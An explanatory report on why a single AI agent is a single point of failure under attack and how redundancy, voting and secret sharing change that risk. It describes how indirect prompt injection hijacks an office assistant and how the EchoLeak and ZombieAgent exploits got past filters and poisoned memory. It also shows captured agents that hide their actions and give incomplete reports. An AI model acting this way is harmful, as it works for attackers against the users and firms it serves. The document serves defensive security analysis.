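# Centralised Single-Agent Architectures and the Single Point of Failure Under Attack

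## Centralised agents and single points of failure

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it reads inputs, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A centralised single agent holds all the decision-making, information, credentials and memory for a task. It closely fits the definition of a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops the whole system, because nothing else in the system can do its work. An attacker who gains control of the loop can do something worse than stop the agent, which is to leave it running with all its access and have it work for someone else. Security researchers call a component in that state compromised.

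The usual suggestion for removing this weakness is to split the work among several agents. Whether that removes the weakness or only moves it elsewhere depends on how the agents connect, whether one can stand in for another, and what sort of attacker the system faces.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent adds several parts around the model. For example, a small firm might run an office assistant that reads incoming email, opens customer files and pays invoices.

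The model chooses each next step. Its context window is the text it can take in at one time, made up of the firm's standing instructions, the current request, and any emails and files the assistant has opened. The tools are functions such as "search the mailbox", "open a file" and "make a payment". The model writes a tool's name and settings, and ordinary software executes the call. The credentials are the mailbox password, database login and bank authorisation that make those services accept the call. Memory is a set of notes outside the context window that the assistant can read weeks later, such as a note that a certain supplier bills on the first of the month.

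Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of this loop as three short equations. Let hₜ be the history at step t, meaning everything the agent has done and seen so far. Then:

- aₜ = π(hₜ): the model, π, picks an action on the basis of the history;
- oₜ = E(aₜ): the environment, E, returns an observation, such as the text of an email;
- hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ): the software appends the action and the observation to the history.

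The history starts with the task description, and the software shortens it when it exceeds the context window. The third line matters most for security because whatever the environment returns becomes input to later decisions. A stranger's email enters the history by the same operation as a bank balance, and nothing in the equations marks one piece of text as an instruction and another as information. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the whole loop: hostile text can influence the agent's later state, and a corrupted decision can change files, send messages or use privileged functions.

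The attacker in the office example can only send email to the firm. He has no password, no account on the assistant and no access to the firm's servers. He wants the customer files, a payment, or both.

### One agent or several

Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one with a single "reasoning locus", in which all perception, planning and action happen in one sequential loop under one model instance. An agent that uses many tools, or criticises its own drafts before acting, is still a single agent. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say that a multi-agent system has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. Those participants may all run on the same underlying model, so the number of models does not determine whether a system is multi-agent. Three copies of one model that exchange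 messages form a multi-agent system, while a loop that plans, criticises and verifies in turn may not.

A system's topology is the pattern of who communicates with whom. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares a standalone agent with the star, the chain and the mesh. A group of voting agents is a fifth arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who communicates with whom | The office job in this form |
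|---|---|---|
| Centralised single agent | There are no other agents | One agent reads the mail, opens the files and pays |
| Star | Each agent communicates only with a central orchestrator | An orchestrator hands work to a mail agent, a file agent and a payment agent, and combines their results |
| Chain | Each agent passes its output to the next | The mail agent extracts the invoice, the file agent checks it against the records, the payment agent pays |
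| Mesh | Agents message one another directly | The same three agents settle among themselves what to pay |
| Voting group | Agents answer separately and a counting rule combines the answers | Three agents judge the same invoice, and the payment goes out if two approve |

A star architecture has many agents but one central orchestrator. Kim and colleagues call this multi-agent design "centralised" and note that the orchestrator becomes a bottleneck. Baek and colleagues describe the security risk: an attacker who compromises the orchestrator, or the rules by which it assigns work, can influence several agents at once. If a firm replaces its office assistant with an orchestrator and three workers, the whole system depends on the new orchestrator.

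A chain has no agent in charge, but errors can pass from one agent to the next. A false invoice that gets past the mail agent reaches the payment agent as another agent's finished work. In a mesh, no single agent controls the whole system, but each agent needs a way to tell which peers to trust. A voting group needs something to count the votes, and the counter can be a single point of failure. Running agents in parallel is not the same as voting. In the "independent" design that Kim and colleagues tested, several agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them, so wrong answers went unchallenged.

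### From breakdown to capture

The term "single point of failure" comes from reliability engineering. NASA (2018) defines it as an independent element of a system, whether hardware, software or human, whose failure would cause the loss of the mission's objectives, the hardware or the crew. Engineers do not always manage to remove such elements, but a system can still work if each one is very unlikely to fail. The James Webb Space Telescope works despite having had 344 of them between countdown and useful operation, a figure that Control Global's *Single Points Of Failure Pose Hidden Risks In Control Systems* attributes to Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science.

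Duplicating a part does not always remove a single point of failure. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) describes two aircraft engines that share one fuel pump, so a pump failure can stop both. The orchestrator in a star topology is in the same position as the pump. NASA requires its space systems to survive at least one failure without catastrophe. It adds that redundancy alone does not meet this requirement, since identical backups can all fail under the same unexpected conditions.

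A component can also fail by doing the wrong thing. NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) calls this malfunction, distinguishes it from loss of function, and criticises designers who analyse only loss of function. A spare parachute, for example, helps if the main one never opens, but not if the main one opens during launch.

Capture is a malfunction that someone causes deliberately. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a shared vocabulary for accidents and attacks. A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the service that users receive goes wrong. A fault from outside can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability that lets it in. Attackers search for vulnerabilities and prefer those that give access to something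 valuable, such as a bank account, whereas an accidental fault such as radiation reaches one only by chance.

The attacker also has reason to hide what he has done. The same NASA paper counts a component as having integrity if its output is either correct or *detectably* incorrect. Much fault-tolerant design depends on the system noticing incorrect output and switching to a backup, but an attacker aims for incorrect output that looks correct. Baek and colleagues add that a compromised agent can deliberately conceal its behaviour from supervisors and tell different peers different things, unlike an agent that errs independently.

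Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a malicious email has a 1% chance of fooling the office assistant, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred emails works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is higher if attackers learn from their failures, and lower if the firm notices the early attempts and blocks the sender. A failure rate that would be tolerable in a machine part is therefore little evidence of safety when an attacker can keep trying at almost no cost.

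Under attack, a single point of failure is a component whose capture gives control of the whole system. A component can fit this meaning without fitting the ordinary one, in which its breakdown stops the whole system, and the reverse is also possible. The failure of a power supply may stop everything, yet an attacker who controls it can do little more than switch things off. If the firm keeps a second payment agent as a spare, with its own bank authorisation, the breakdown of either agent does no harm, but an attacker who captures either one can empty the account.

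### What an attacker can take

Avižienis and colleagues divide security into three parts. Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information, integrity is the absence of unauthorised alterations, and availability is readiness to give correct service to authorised users.

A single email to the office assistant can compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. The firm loses confidentiality if the assistant sends the customer list to the attacker. It loses integrity if the assistant pays a real invoice into the wrong account or writes the attacker's bank details into a supplier's record. It loses availability if the email makes the assistant recheck its work endlessly, leaving genuine invoices unpaid.

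Redundancy affects availability, integrity and confidentiality differently. A spare agent restores availability, but it protects integrity only if the agents check one another before a payment goes out. Extra copies can weaken confidentiality because each copy that can open the customer files is another place from which they can leak, and outvoting a compromised copy afterwards cannot undo the leak.

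### Three attackers

The attacker who emails the office assistant is an outsider using indirect prompt injection. He hides instructions in an email, web page, document or tool output that the agent will read, so that the model follows them. He never communicates with the agent directly, and the firm's staff may never see his text.

A malicious user attacks the system through legitimate access. For example, a bookkeeper might tell the firm's assistant to pay money into her own account. She has a right to give it instructions, so what matters is whether the assistant refuses this one. Hagag and colleagues study this kind of attacker, who supplies harmful tasks in ordinary language and cannot change the model or the system's code.

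The remaining attacker already controls a component, which might be one agent in a team, or the memory store or an outside supplier's tool in a single-agent system. Yang and colleagues distinguish control of a participating agent from control of shared infrastructure such as the coordinator, the router or the common memory. This distinction is useful because capturing one worker in a star has very different consequences from capturing the orchestrator. They also warn that position alone does not determine an attacker's power, because two attackers in the same place may be able to alter different messages, tools or permissions.

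A result about one of these attackers does not carry over to the others. For example, a group vote may withstand one lying member but still fail when every member reads the same malicious document. In a centralised single agent, the planted email and the bookkeeper's order both enter the same context window, and the agent can act on either with the same credentials.

Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents experimentally and released code, data or other materials, and found that most of the evidence came from single-agent settings. Researchers have therefore tested single agents more than teams, but this does not show which design is more secure.

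### Specialists are not spares

Much of the intuition that several agents are safer than one comes from replication, where several components do the same job and the others can replace or outvote a faulty one. Many agent teams instead specialise, giving each component a different job.

One of the test systems that Hagag and colleagues built divides control of a web browser among four specialist agents, one to open pages, one to fill in forms, one to scroll and one to click. The system has no redundancy, so if the clicking agent fails, no other agent can click, and any task that needs a click stops there.

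A team of agents is less reliable than a single agent when the job needs every member and the members fail independently. If four agents each work 99% of the time, the job succeeds 0.99⁴ of the time, or about 96%, compared with 99% for one agent. Replication instead makes the system more reliable than a single agent, as long as one working copy is enough and the copies do not share a weakness.

Specialisation can still help against an attacker by limiting each agent's permissions. If the mail agent cannot open customer files or make payments, an attacker who captures it gains less than one who captures the whole office assistant. This benefit disappears if the payment agent acts on whatever the mail agent passes along. Specialisation may also have a drawback. Before running their tests, Hagag and colleagues hypothesised that an agent with a narrow instruction may not see enough of the task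 to recognise that it is harmful.

### Why builders still choose one agent

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single agent is easier to build and reason about. It also keeps the whole task in view, whereas agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses detail. However, a single agent can struggle with work that needs parallel reasoning, specialist roles or a critical second opinion.

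Kim and colleagues measured coordination overhead across 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. Relative to a single agent, the overhead was 58% for agents that worked independently, 285% for the star and 515% for a star whose workers could also message one another. The star's effect on scores depended on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could pursue separate lines of research at once, it raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, it cut the score from 0.568 to 0.282.

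Adding agents tended to stop improving performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This is a rule of thumb at best, because the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also now well behind the best current models. If the pattern holds, however, better models strengthen the case for staying with one agent. The study's closest match to the office assistant is Workbench, which tests common business tasks. On it, the multi-agent designs ranged from 11% worse than a single agent to 6% better.

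## How one successful attack takes over a single agent

The attacker who can only send email to the firm writes under the name of a regular supplier. His message looks like a routine note about an invoice, but it also contains instructions for the assistant. Nobody at the firm opens it. The next morning a manager asks the assistant to go through the new mail and pay what is due, so the assistant reads the message.

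### From an email to a payment

The takeover starts when the software adds the email to the agent's history, from which the model chooses every later action.

The model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data in that history. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. Developers label the parts of the input and train models to give the firm's instructions more weight than the contents of an email. This makes the attack less likely to work, but nothing blocks it when the training fails.

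Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can defend a database by checking input against a fixed format. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that this check is unreliable for natural language, which has no fixed format. The paper traces the indirect form of the attack to Greshake and colleagues, who in 2023 used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules.

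The assistant would normally compare the invoice with the supplier's record. Once the email influences the model, the assistant instead replaces the bank details in that record, pays the invoice into the new account and attaches the customer list to its reply. Every step uses a tool that the firm provided for ordinary work.

The assistant makes the tool calls with the firm's authority and passwords, so the attacker doesn't need a password. The bank receives a valid request from a customer with money in the account.

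Memory carries the change into later sessions. If the assistant saves a note that the supplier has a new account, that note enters the context next month as the firm's own record, and deleting the email does not remove it.

At the end, the assistant tells the manager that it has updated one record and paid four invoices. This is accurate but omits the customer list. The manager could find out what happened by reading the mailbox and the bank statement, but she uses the assistant to avoid that work.

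### Why nothing later in the loop objects

Many builders add a step in which the agent reviews its own work before acting. In a single agent, the same model with the same history produces the plan, the action, the review and the report. If the email has led the model to treat the new bank details as genuine, the model checks the payment against those details during the review and finds that they match.

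A second look by the same model still has some value, because its output varies from run to run and a direct question about suspicious instructions may produce a different answer. But it is not an independent check. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model falls for 3% of malicious emails. If a separate checker with no shared weakness misses 10% of malicious emails, 0.3% get past both. If the model instead reviews its own work and misses 90% of the emails that have already fooled it, 2.7% get through, only slightly fewer than with no review. The checker's accuracy on the cases the planner got wrong therefore matters more than its general accuracy.

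The ordinary software around the model does not treat the email as instructions, so it could block the malicious payment. But in the office assistant, this software checks only that the call has the right form and that the credentials work, and the payment passes both checks.

### Authority from two sources

This kind of misuse is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the staff had given it permission to write in its own directory, which contained the company's billing file. When one user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that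 directory.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, but became unsafe when someone added the licence. The office assistant likewise acts on a stranger's text with the firm's authority. It is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect, because the user at Tymshare could supply only a file name, whereas the sender of an email can supply a whole plan.

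Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would have used a token from the user to write the debugging output, and the user had no token for the billing file. An agent's tools can work the same way, but if the model holds several tokens, the email in its context can still influence which one it uses.

Such a takeover lets an attacker steal data if the agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The office assistant has all three because it can read the customer files, receive mail and send mail. A single tool can also provide all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-storage site GitHub that could read public comments, open private projects and publish changes.

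The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an agent that doesn't meet it can still be dangerous. To redirect a payment, an attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has a tool that moves money.

### EchoLeak and ZombieAgent

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats, met all three conditions in 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, a security research group, used a single email to extract data from it. The email sat in the mailbox until an employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant. Instructions in the email led the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to display the image, it sent the address containing that information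 to the attacker, without the employee having to click on anything.

The attack got past several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for injection, but the email read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the answer gave the employee no clue to the source.

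Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program that gets a privileged one to open files on its behalf, which is the problem Hardy described. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and any documents it had fetched. Ravia calls this a complete compromise of data integrity, but a leak is usually classed as a breach of confidentiality. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and said it had affected no customers.

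Radware's *ZombieAgent*, disclosed in January 2026, alters the assistant's memory, which EchoLeak did not need to do. It targets ChatGPT when it is connected to services such as the user's mailbox. When the user shares one document containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT writes two rules into its memory. The first makes it look up an email from the attacker and follow its contents whenever the user sends a message. The second makes it save any sensitive information the user mentions. Both rules still apply in new chats. OpenAI had restricted the use of memory and outside services in the same chat, but Radware found an order of use that the restriction did not cover. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

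Radware's accompanying advisory, *ZombieAgent* (2026), explains why a victim would struggle to notice the attack. The user receives a normal summary while the attacker's tasks run on the AI provider's servers, so nothing unusual appears on the user's company network. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later.

Both cases are demonstrations by companies that sell protection against such attacks, and neither documents an actual theft. They are good evidence that an outsider could take over widely used products despite their safeguards, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. The weakness is widespread. Willison lists 14 other products in which he saw the same kind of data theft demonstrated between April 2023 and February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This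 blocks that route, but the model remains just as likely to follow planted instructions.

### The four failures NVIDIA kept finding

Badly configured agents are easier to attack. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, reports on six months of tests by the company's red team, specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The team found the same four failures in agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day, whatever software the agents used.

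The most common weakness the testers found was a lack of access control. Several agents each held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network, so any colleague could act as that employee. Many agents also had a tool that ran arbitrary commands on the computer, which NVIDIA considers the greatest risk. Removing that tool is not always enough, since an agent that can write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later executes. Agents without limits on outgoing connections could send data anywhere or give the testers a direct connection to the machine. Many agents could also read passwords and access keys stored in plain text.

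The usual defence was a written instruction to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. Neither worked well. Agents regularly complied when testers claimed to be debugging or to be administrators, and one agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. The judging models tended to approve commands that install software or run tests because programmers use them all the time, but an attacker who controls the input to these commands can use them to run anything.

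NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or how many were compromised. In most of its examples, the testers could also talk to the agent directly, so their access was closer to a dishonest insider's than to that of an outsider who can only send email.

### How often attacks succeed

Some developers now publish injection rates in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but disclosure varies widely. In May 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

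The best like-for-like comparison comes from a test by the security firm Gray Swan that allows the attacker up to 15 attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes most of the results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figure for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
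|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 1 − 0.969¹⁵ of the time, or about 38%, nearly twice the reported rate. The gap was wider for an older model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time and 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, where independence would predict 99%. The likely reason is that almost every attempt fails in some situations, while in others an attempt soon succeeds. On average, persistence therefore helps an attacker less than the simple formula suggests, but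 that does not protect a firm whose own set-up is one of the weak ones.

An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attackers failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

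Newer models have improved on these numbers. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

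In OpenAI's own tests, the average success rates for indirect attacks were 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Luna was therefore the most robust of the three, whereas it was the least robust in Gray Swan's test. For the later GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure from OpenAI that implies a success rate of 2.87%, but this comes second-hand from a small news site.

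Low rates can also reflect an easy test. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, and it has trained a model to find new attacks. Models still differ widely. In a later Gray Swan comparison, attack success rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which does not give the number of attempts.

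### How much falls with the agent

The damage from a successful attack depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose the firm also has a website agent whose only tool looks up the opening hours. It is a single point of failure, since nothing else answers visitors, but an attacker who captures it can do little more than give them false times or rude replies. Its blast radius, meaning everything an attacker can reach or change after compromising it, is small. An agent that controls a browser has a far larger blast radius because, as Anthropic notes, it can visit sites, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

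However, an agent that can only read is not always safe. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own. The attack worked because the browser sent the data when it displayed the answer. The website agent is harmless because the opening hours it reads are public. If its one tool read the customer files instead, a captured agent could reveal them to any visitor who asked.

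An attacker who controls the model also cannot always make free use of the systems around it. After manipulating the model, the attack on Copilot still had to get past the link filter and the image restrictions, either of which could have stopped it. Where firms had properly limited outgoing connections, NVIDIA's testers had to work through the agent itself. They had to keep it complying with their requests, get around filters on its output and restart sessions when it began to refuse, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

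In other cases the damage reaches beyond the agent. NVIDIA's testers often collected an agent's credentials and used them elsewhere. When outgoing connections were closed, they sometimes got the agent to reveal the credentials in the chat window. If the office assistant reveals the bank authorisation, the firm has to cancel the authorisation as well as switch off the assistant to end the attack.

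### Attacks that only stop the agent

Narrow permissions do little against an attacker who wants to stop the agent, because even the website agent can be kept from finishing its answers. A planted email might trap the office assistant in endless rechecking, or lead it to hold every payment until a nonexistent director approves it.

An endless loop also gets expensive quickly. If each step adds k tokens (the fragments of text that models process) to the history and the model rereads the whole history every time, n steps require k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens of reading. At 1,000 tokens a step, ten steps require 55,000 tokens and a hundred steps require about five million, roughly 92 times as many. The formula applies until the software begins to shorten the history.

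A limit on steps or spending caps the bill, but the assistant still stops when it reaches the limit. Safeguards can also stop it. If the firm's software shuts the assistant down whenever it detects an injection, the attacker can stop all work by sending an email that is certain to trigger the shutdown. It is better to set the suspicious message aside and carry on with the rest.

A spare assistant could take over, but if it works through the same mailbox it will open the same email.

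## How much redundancy protects: votes, quorums and thresholds

The firm can avoid relying on the shared mailbox by sending invoices to its spare assistant through another channel, such as a supplier website, so that the spare becomes a working standby. In a common design, the active copy sends a "still running" signal every few seconds, and the standby starts work when the signal stops. If each copy is down 1% of the time and the two fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time.

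An attacker who hijacks the active copy leaves it running, so its signal continues and the manager still gets her reports. The standby stays idle while the money goes to the attacker's account. Someone could switch to the standby by hand, but only after noticing the theft.

### The odds of capturing a majority

Suppose the firm instead runs n agents that judge every invoice separately, and ordinary software releases a payment once a quorum of m agents approves it. If the agents would otherwise reject a false invoice, an attacker has to capture at least m of them to get it paid.

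Let p be the chance that one attack captures any given agent, independently of the others. The chance that it captures one particular set of i agents and misses the rest is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) such sets, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents out of n. Adding up every outcome that gives the attacker a quorum:

P(at least m of n) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to i = n.

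If an attack captures each agent independently with probability p = 0.1, a single-agent system is captured 10% of the time. The chance of capturing at least two of three agents is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, and the chance of capturing at least three of five is 0.86%.

This advantage shrinks when the attacker can keep trying. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 65% against the single agent, 25% against two of three and 8% against three of five. These figures also assume that the agents fail independently, but copies of the same model tend to be compromised by the same text.

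The calculation for ten attempts assumes that captures do not last, so the attacker must capture two agents with the same email. If captures do last, for example because the email plants a note in an agent's memory, the attacker can collect agents one at a time. After ten attempts he holds any given agent with probability 65%, and at least two of the three with probability 72%, so the firm would have been safer with one agent. If each agent is captured with probability p, a two-of-three vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is smaller than p only when p is below one half, so the vote improves reliability only when each agent is more likely to be sound than captured.

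### Forcing, blocking and leaking

An attacker who wants to stop payments must instead capture n − m + 1 agents, because fewer than m are then left to approve anything. With p = 0.1 and a single attack, the odds are as follows.

| Rule for releasing a payment | Chance of forcing a false payment | Chance of blocking a real one |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
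| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |

Requiring unanimity protects integrity best, but it lets one captured agent block everything. The right quorum depends on whether a wrong action or a missed one does more harm. A firm might require unanimity for a large transfer, since a blocked transfer can wait until someone confirms it by phone. For an emergency valve in a chemical plant, it might let any one of three controllers shut off the flow, because an unnecessary shutdown is less harmful than a missed one.

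No quorum prevents leaks. If every agent holds the key to the firm's bank account, the chance of a leak rises from 10% with one agent to 27% with three and 41% with five.

Threshold secret sharing fixes this. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them rebuild it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. When k = 2, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 11, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. The firm picks a random slope, say 4, and gives each agent one point on the line y = 7 + 4x. The first three agents get the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 4 and 8 after wrapping. Any two agents can work out the line from their points and find the secret at x = 0. An agent with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a line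 that passes through that point. Larger values of k need curves instead of lines.

With the bank key in three pieces and k = 2, the chance that one attack exposes it falls from 27% to 2.8%. The firm can also lose any one piece and still rebuild the key.

The key can still be stolen when it is used. If a program reassembles the key from two pieces to make a payment, an attacker who controls that program gets the key. Secret sharing also suits keys better than working data. The file agent cannot answer a question about a customer from a fragment that reveals nothing, so it needs the readable file, which can leak.

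### The vote counter

So far, ordinary software has collected the votes. With a counter that everyone can trust, a group survives f captured members if it has at least 2f + 1 in total. The f + 1 honest members can outvote the f captured ones, provided they all vote the same way. Three agents tolerate one capture, and five tolerate two.

But the counter is a single point of failure. If an attacker captures it with probability q, and otherwise has to win a two-of-three vote, the chance of success is q + (1 − q) × 2.8%. At q = 10% this is 12.5%, which is worse than with one agent and no vote. At q = 0.1% it is 2.9%. The group is therefore useful only if the counter is much harder to capture than the agents. A short program that compares three fixed answers and reads nothing else can be that secure. A fourth language model that reads the agents' explanations and decides who is right probably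 cannot, because those explanations can carry planted instructions.

### Agreement without a counter

If the members have to count the votes themselves, a captured member can tell different members different things. Engineers call a fault Byzantine when the component may behave arbitrarily in this way. The name comes from a problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, published in 1982. Several generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. The method they use must meet two conditions:

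- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

If one of three generals is a traitor, they cannot guarantee both that a loyal lieutenant obeys a loyal commander and that loyal lieutenants do the same thing. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully tells the first what he heard. The first lieutenant receives the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

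Lamport and colleagues extended this to larger groups. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, then three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of f generals, which is impossible. Any method therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members, which means four for one traitor and seven for two. The paper gives the same bound for rough agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

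With four generals, a simple method tolerates one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of his three reports. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. This method takes 9 messages, and the version for seven generals and two traitors takes 156.

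The bound applies when senders control everything in their messages, including their reports of what others said. If every general signs his orders and nobody can forge a signature, a lieutenant cannot misreport the commander's order, and a commander who sends two different orders leaves signed proof. The problem then has a solution for any number of traitors. However, a signature shows only which agent sent a message. A hijacked agent signs with its own valid key, and the group still needs an honest majority to base a decision on its members' opinions.

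Some builders of agent systems use the smaller number of agents because they assume that nobody is attacking. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses majority votes among 2f + 1 agents and treats a model's errors as crash faults, meaning incorrect but not malicious. That may be reasonable for ordinary errors, since agents that go wrong at random will often give different wrong answers, but an attacker can make every captured agent give the same wrong answer.

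### Discarding the extremes

Some systems have no central vote counter, and their nodes are not all connected to one another. In a power grid or a team of robots, for example, each of many nodes may communicate with only a few neighbours. The nodes can still agree on a common number if each repeatedly replaces its value with an average of its neighbours' values. But if they use a plain average, a single neighbour that reports false values can shift the result to any number.

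In resilient consensus, each node discards the most extreme values before averaging. *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes a family of such rules that need little computing and only local information. In a widely used version called W-MSR, a node that expects at most F dishonest neighbours discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own value.

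Suppose five agents estimate a fair price for an order of office chairs. The four honest ones start at €100, €104, €106 and €110, and the captured one reports €1,000. The plain average is €284. With F = 1, the agent at €100 discards €1,000, has nothing lower to discard, and moves to the average of the remaining four values, €105. The other three honest agents each discard €1,000 and €100 and move to €106.67. After one round, the gap between the highest and lowest honest estimates has shrunk from €10 to €1.67.

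The captured agent has more influence if it reports a less extreme price. If it reports €109, the agent at €100 keeps €109 and discards €110. The method guarantees a result between the lowest and highest starting values of the cooperative members, as *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) states for robots. Here the attacker can push the price towards €110 but not past it. If the honest estimates had ranged from €50 to €500, the same guarantee would give much less protection.

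The guarantee also depends on how the network is connected. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its own group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that W-MSR brings the honest nodes to agreement if each has at most F dishonest neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) adds that 2F-robustness is not always enough. Five agents that all communicate directly with one another just meet the (2F + 1)-robustness condition for F = 1.

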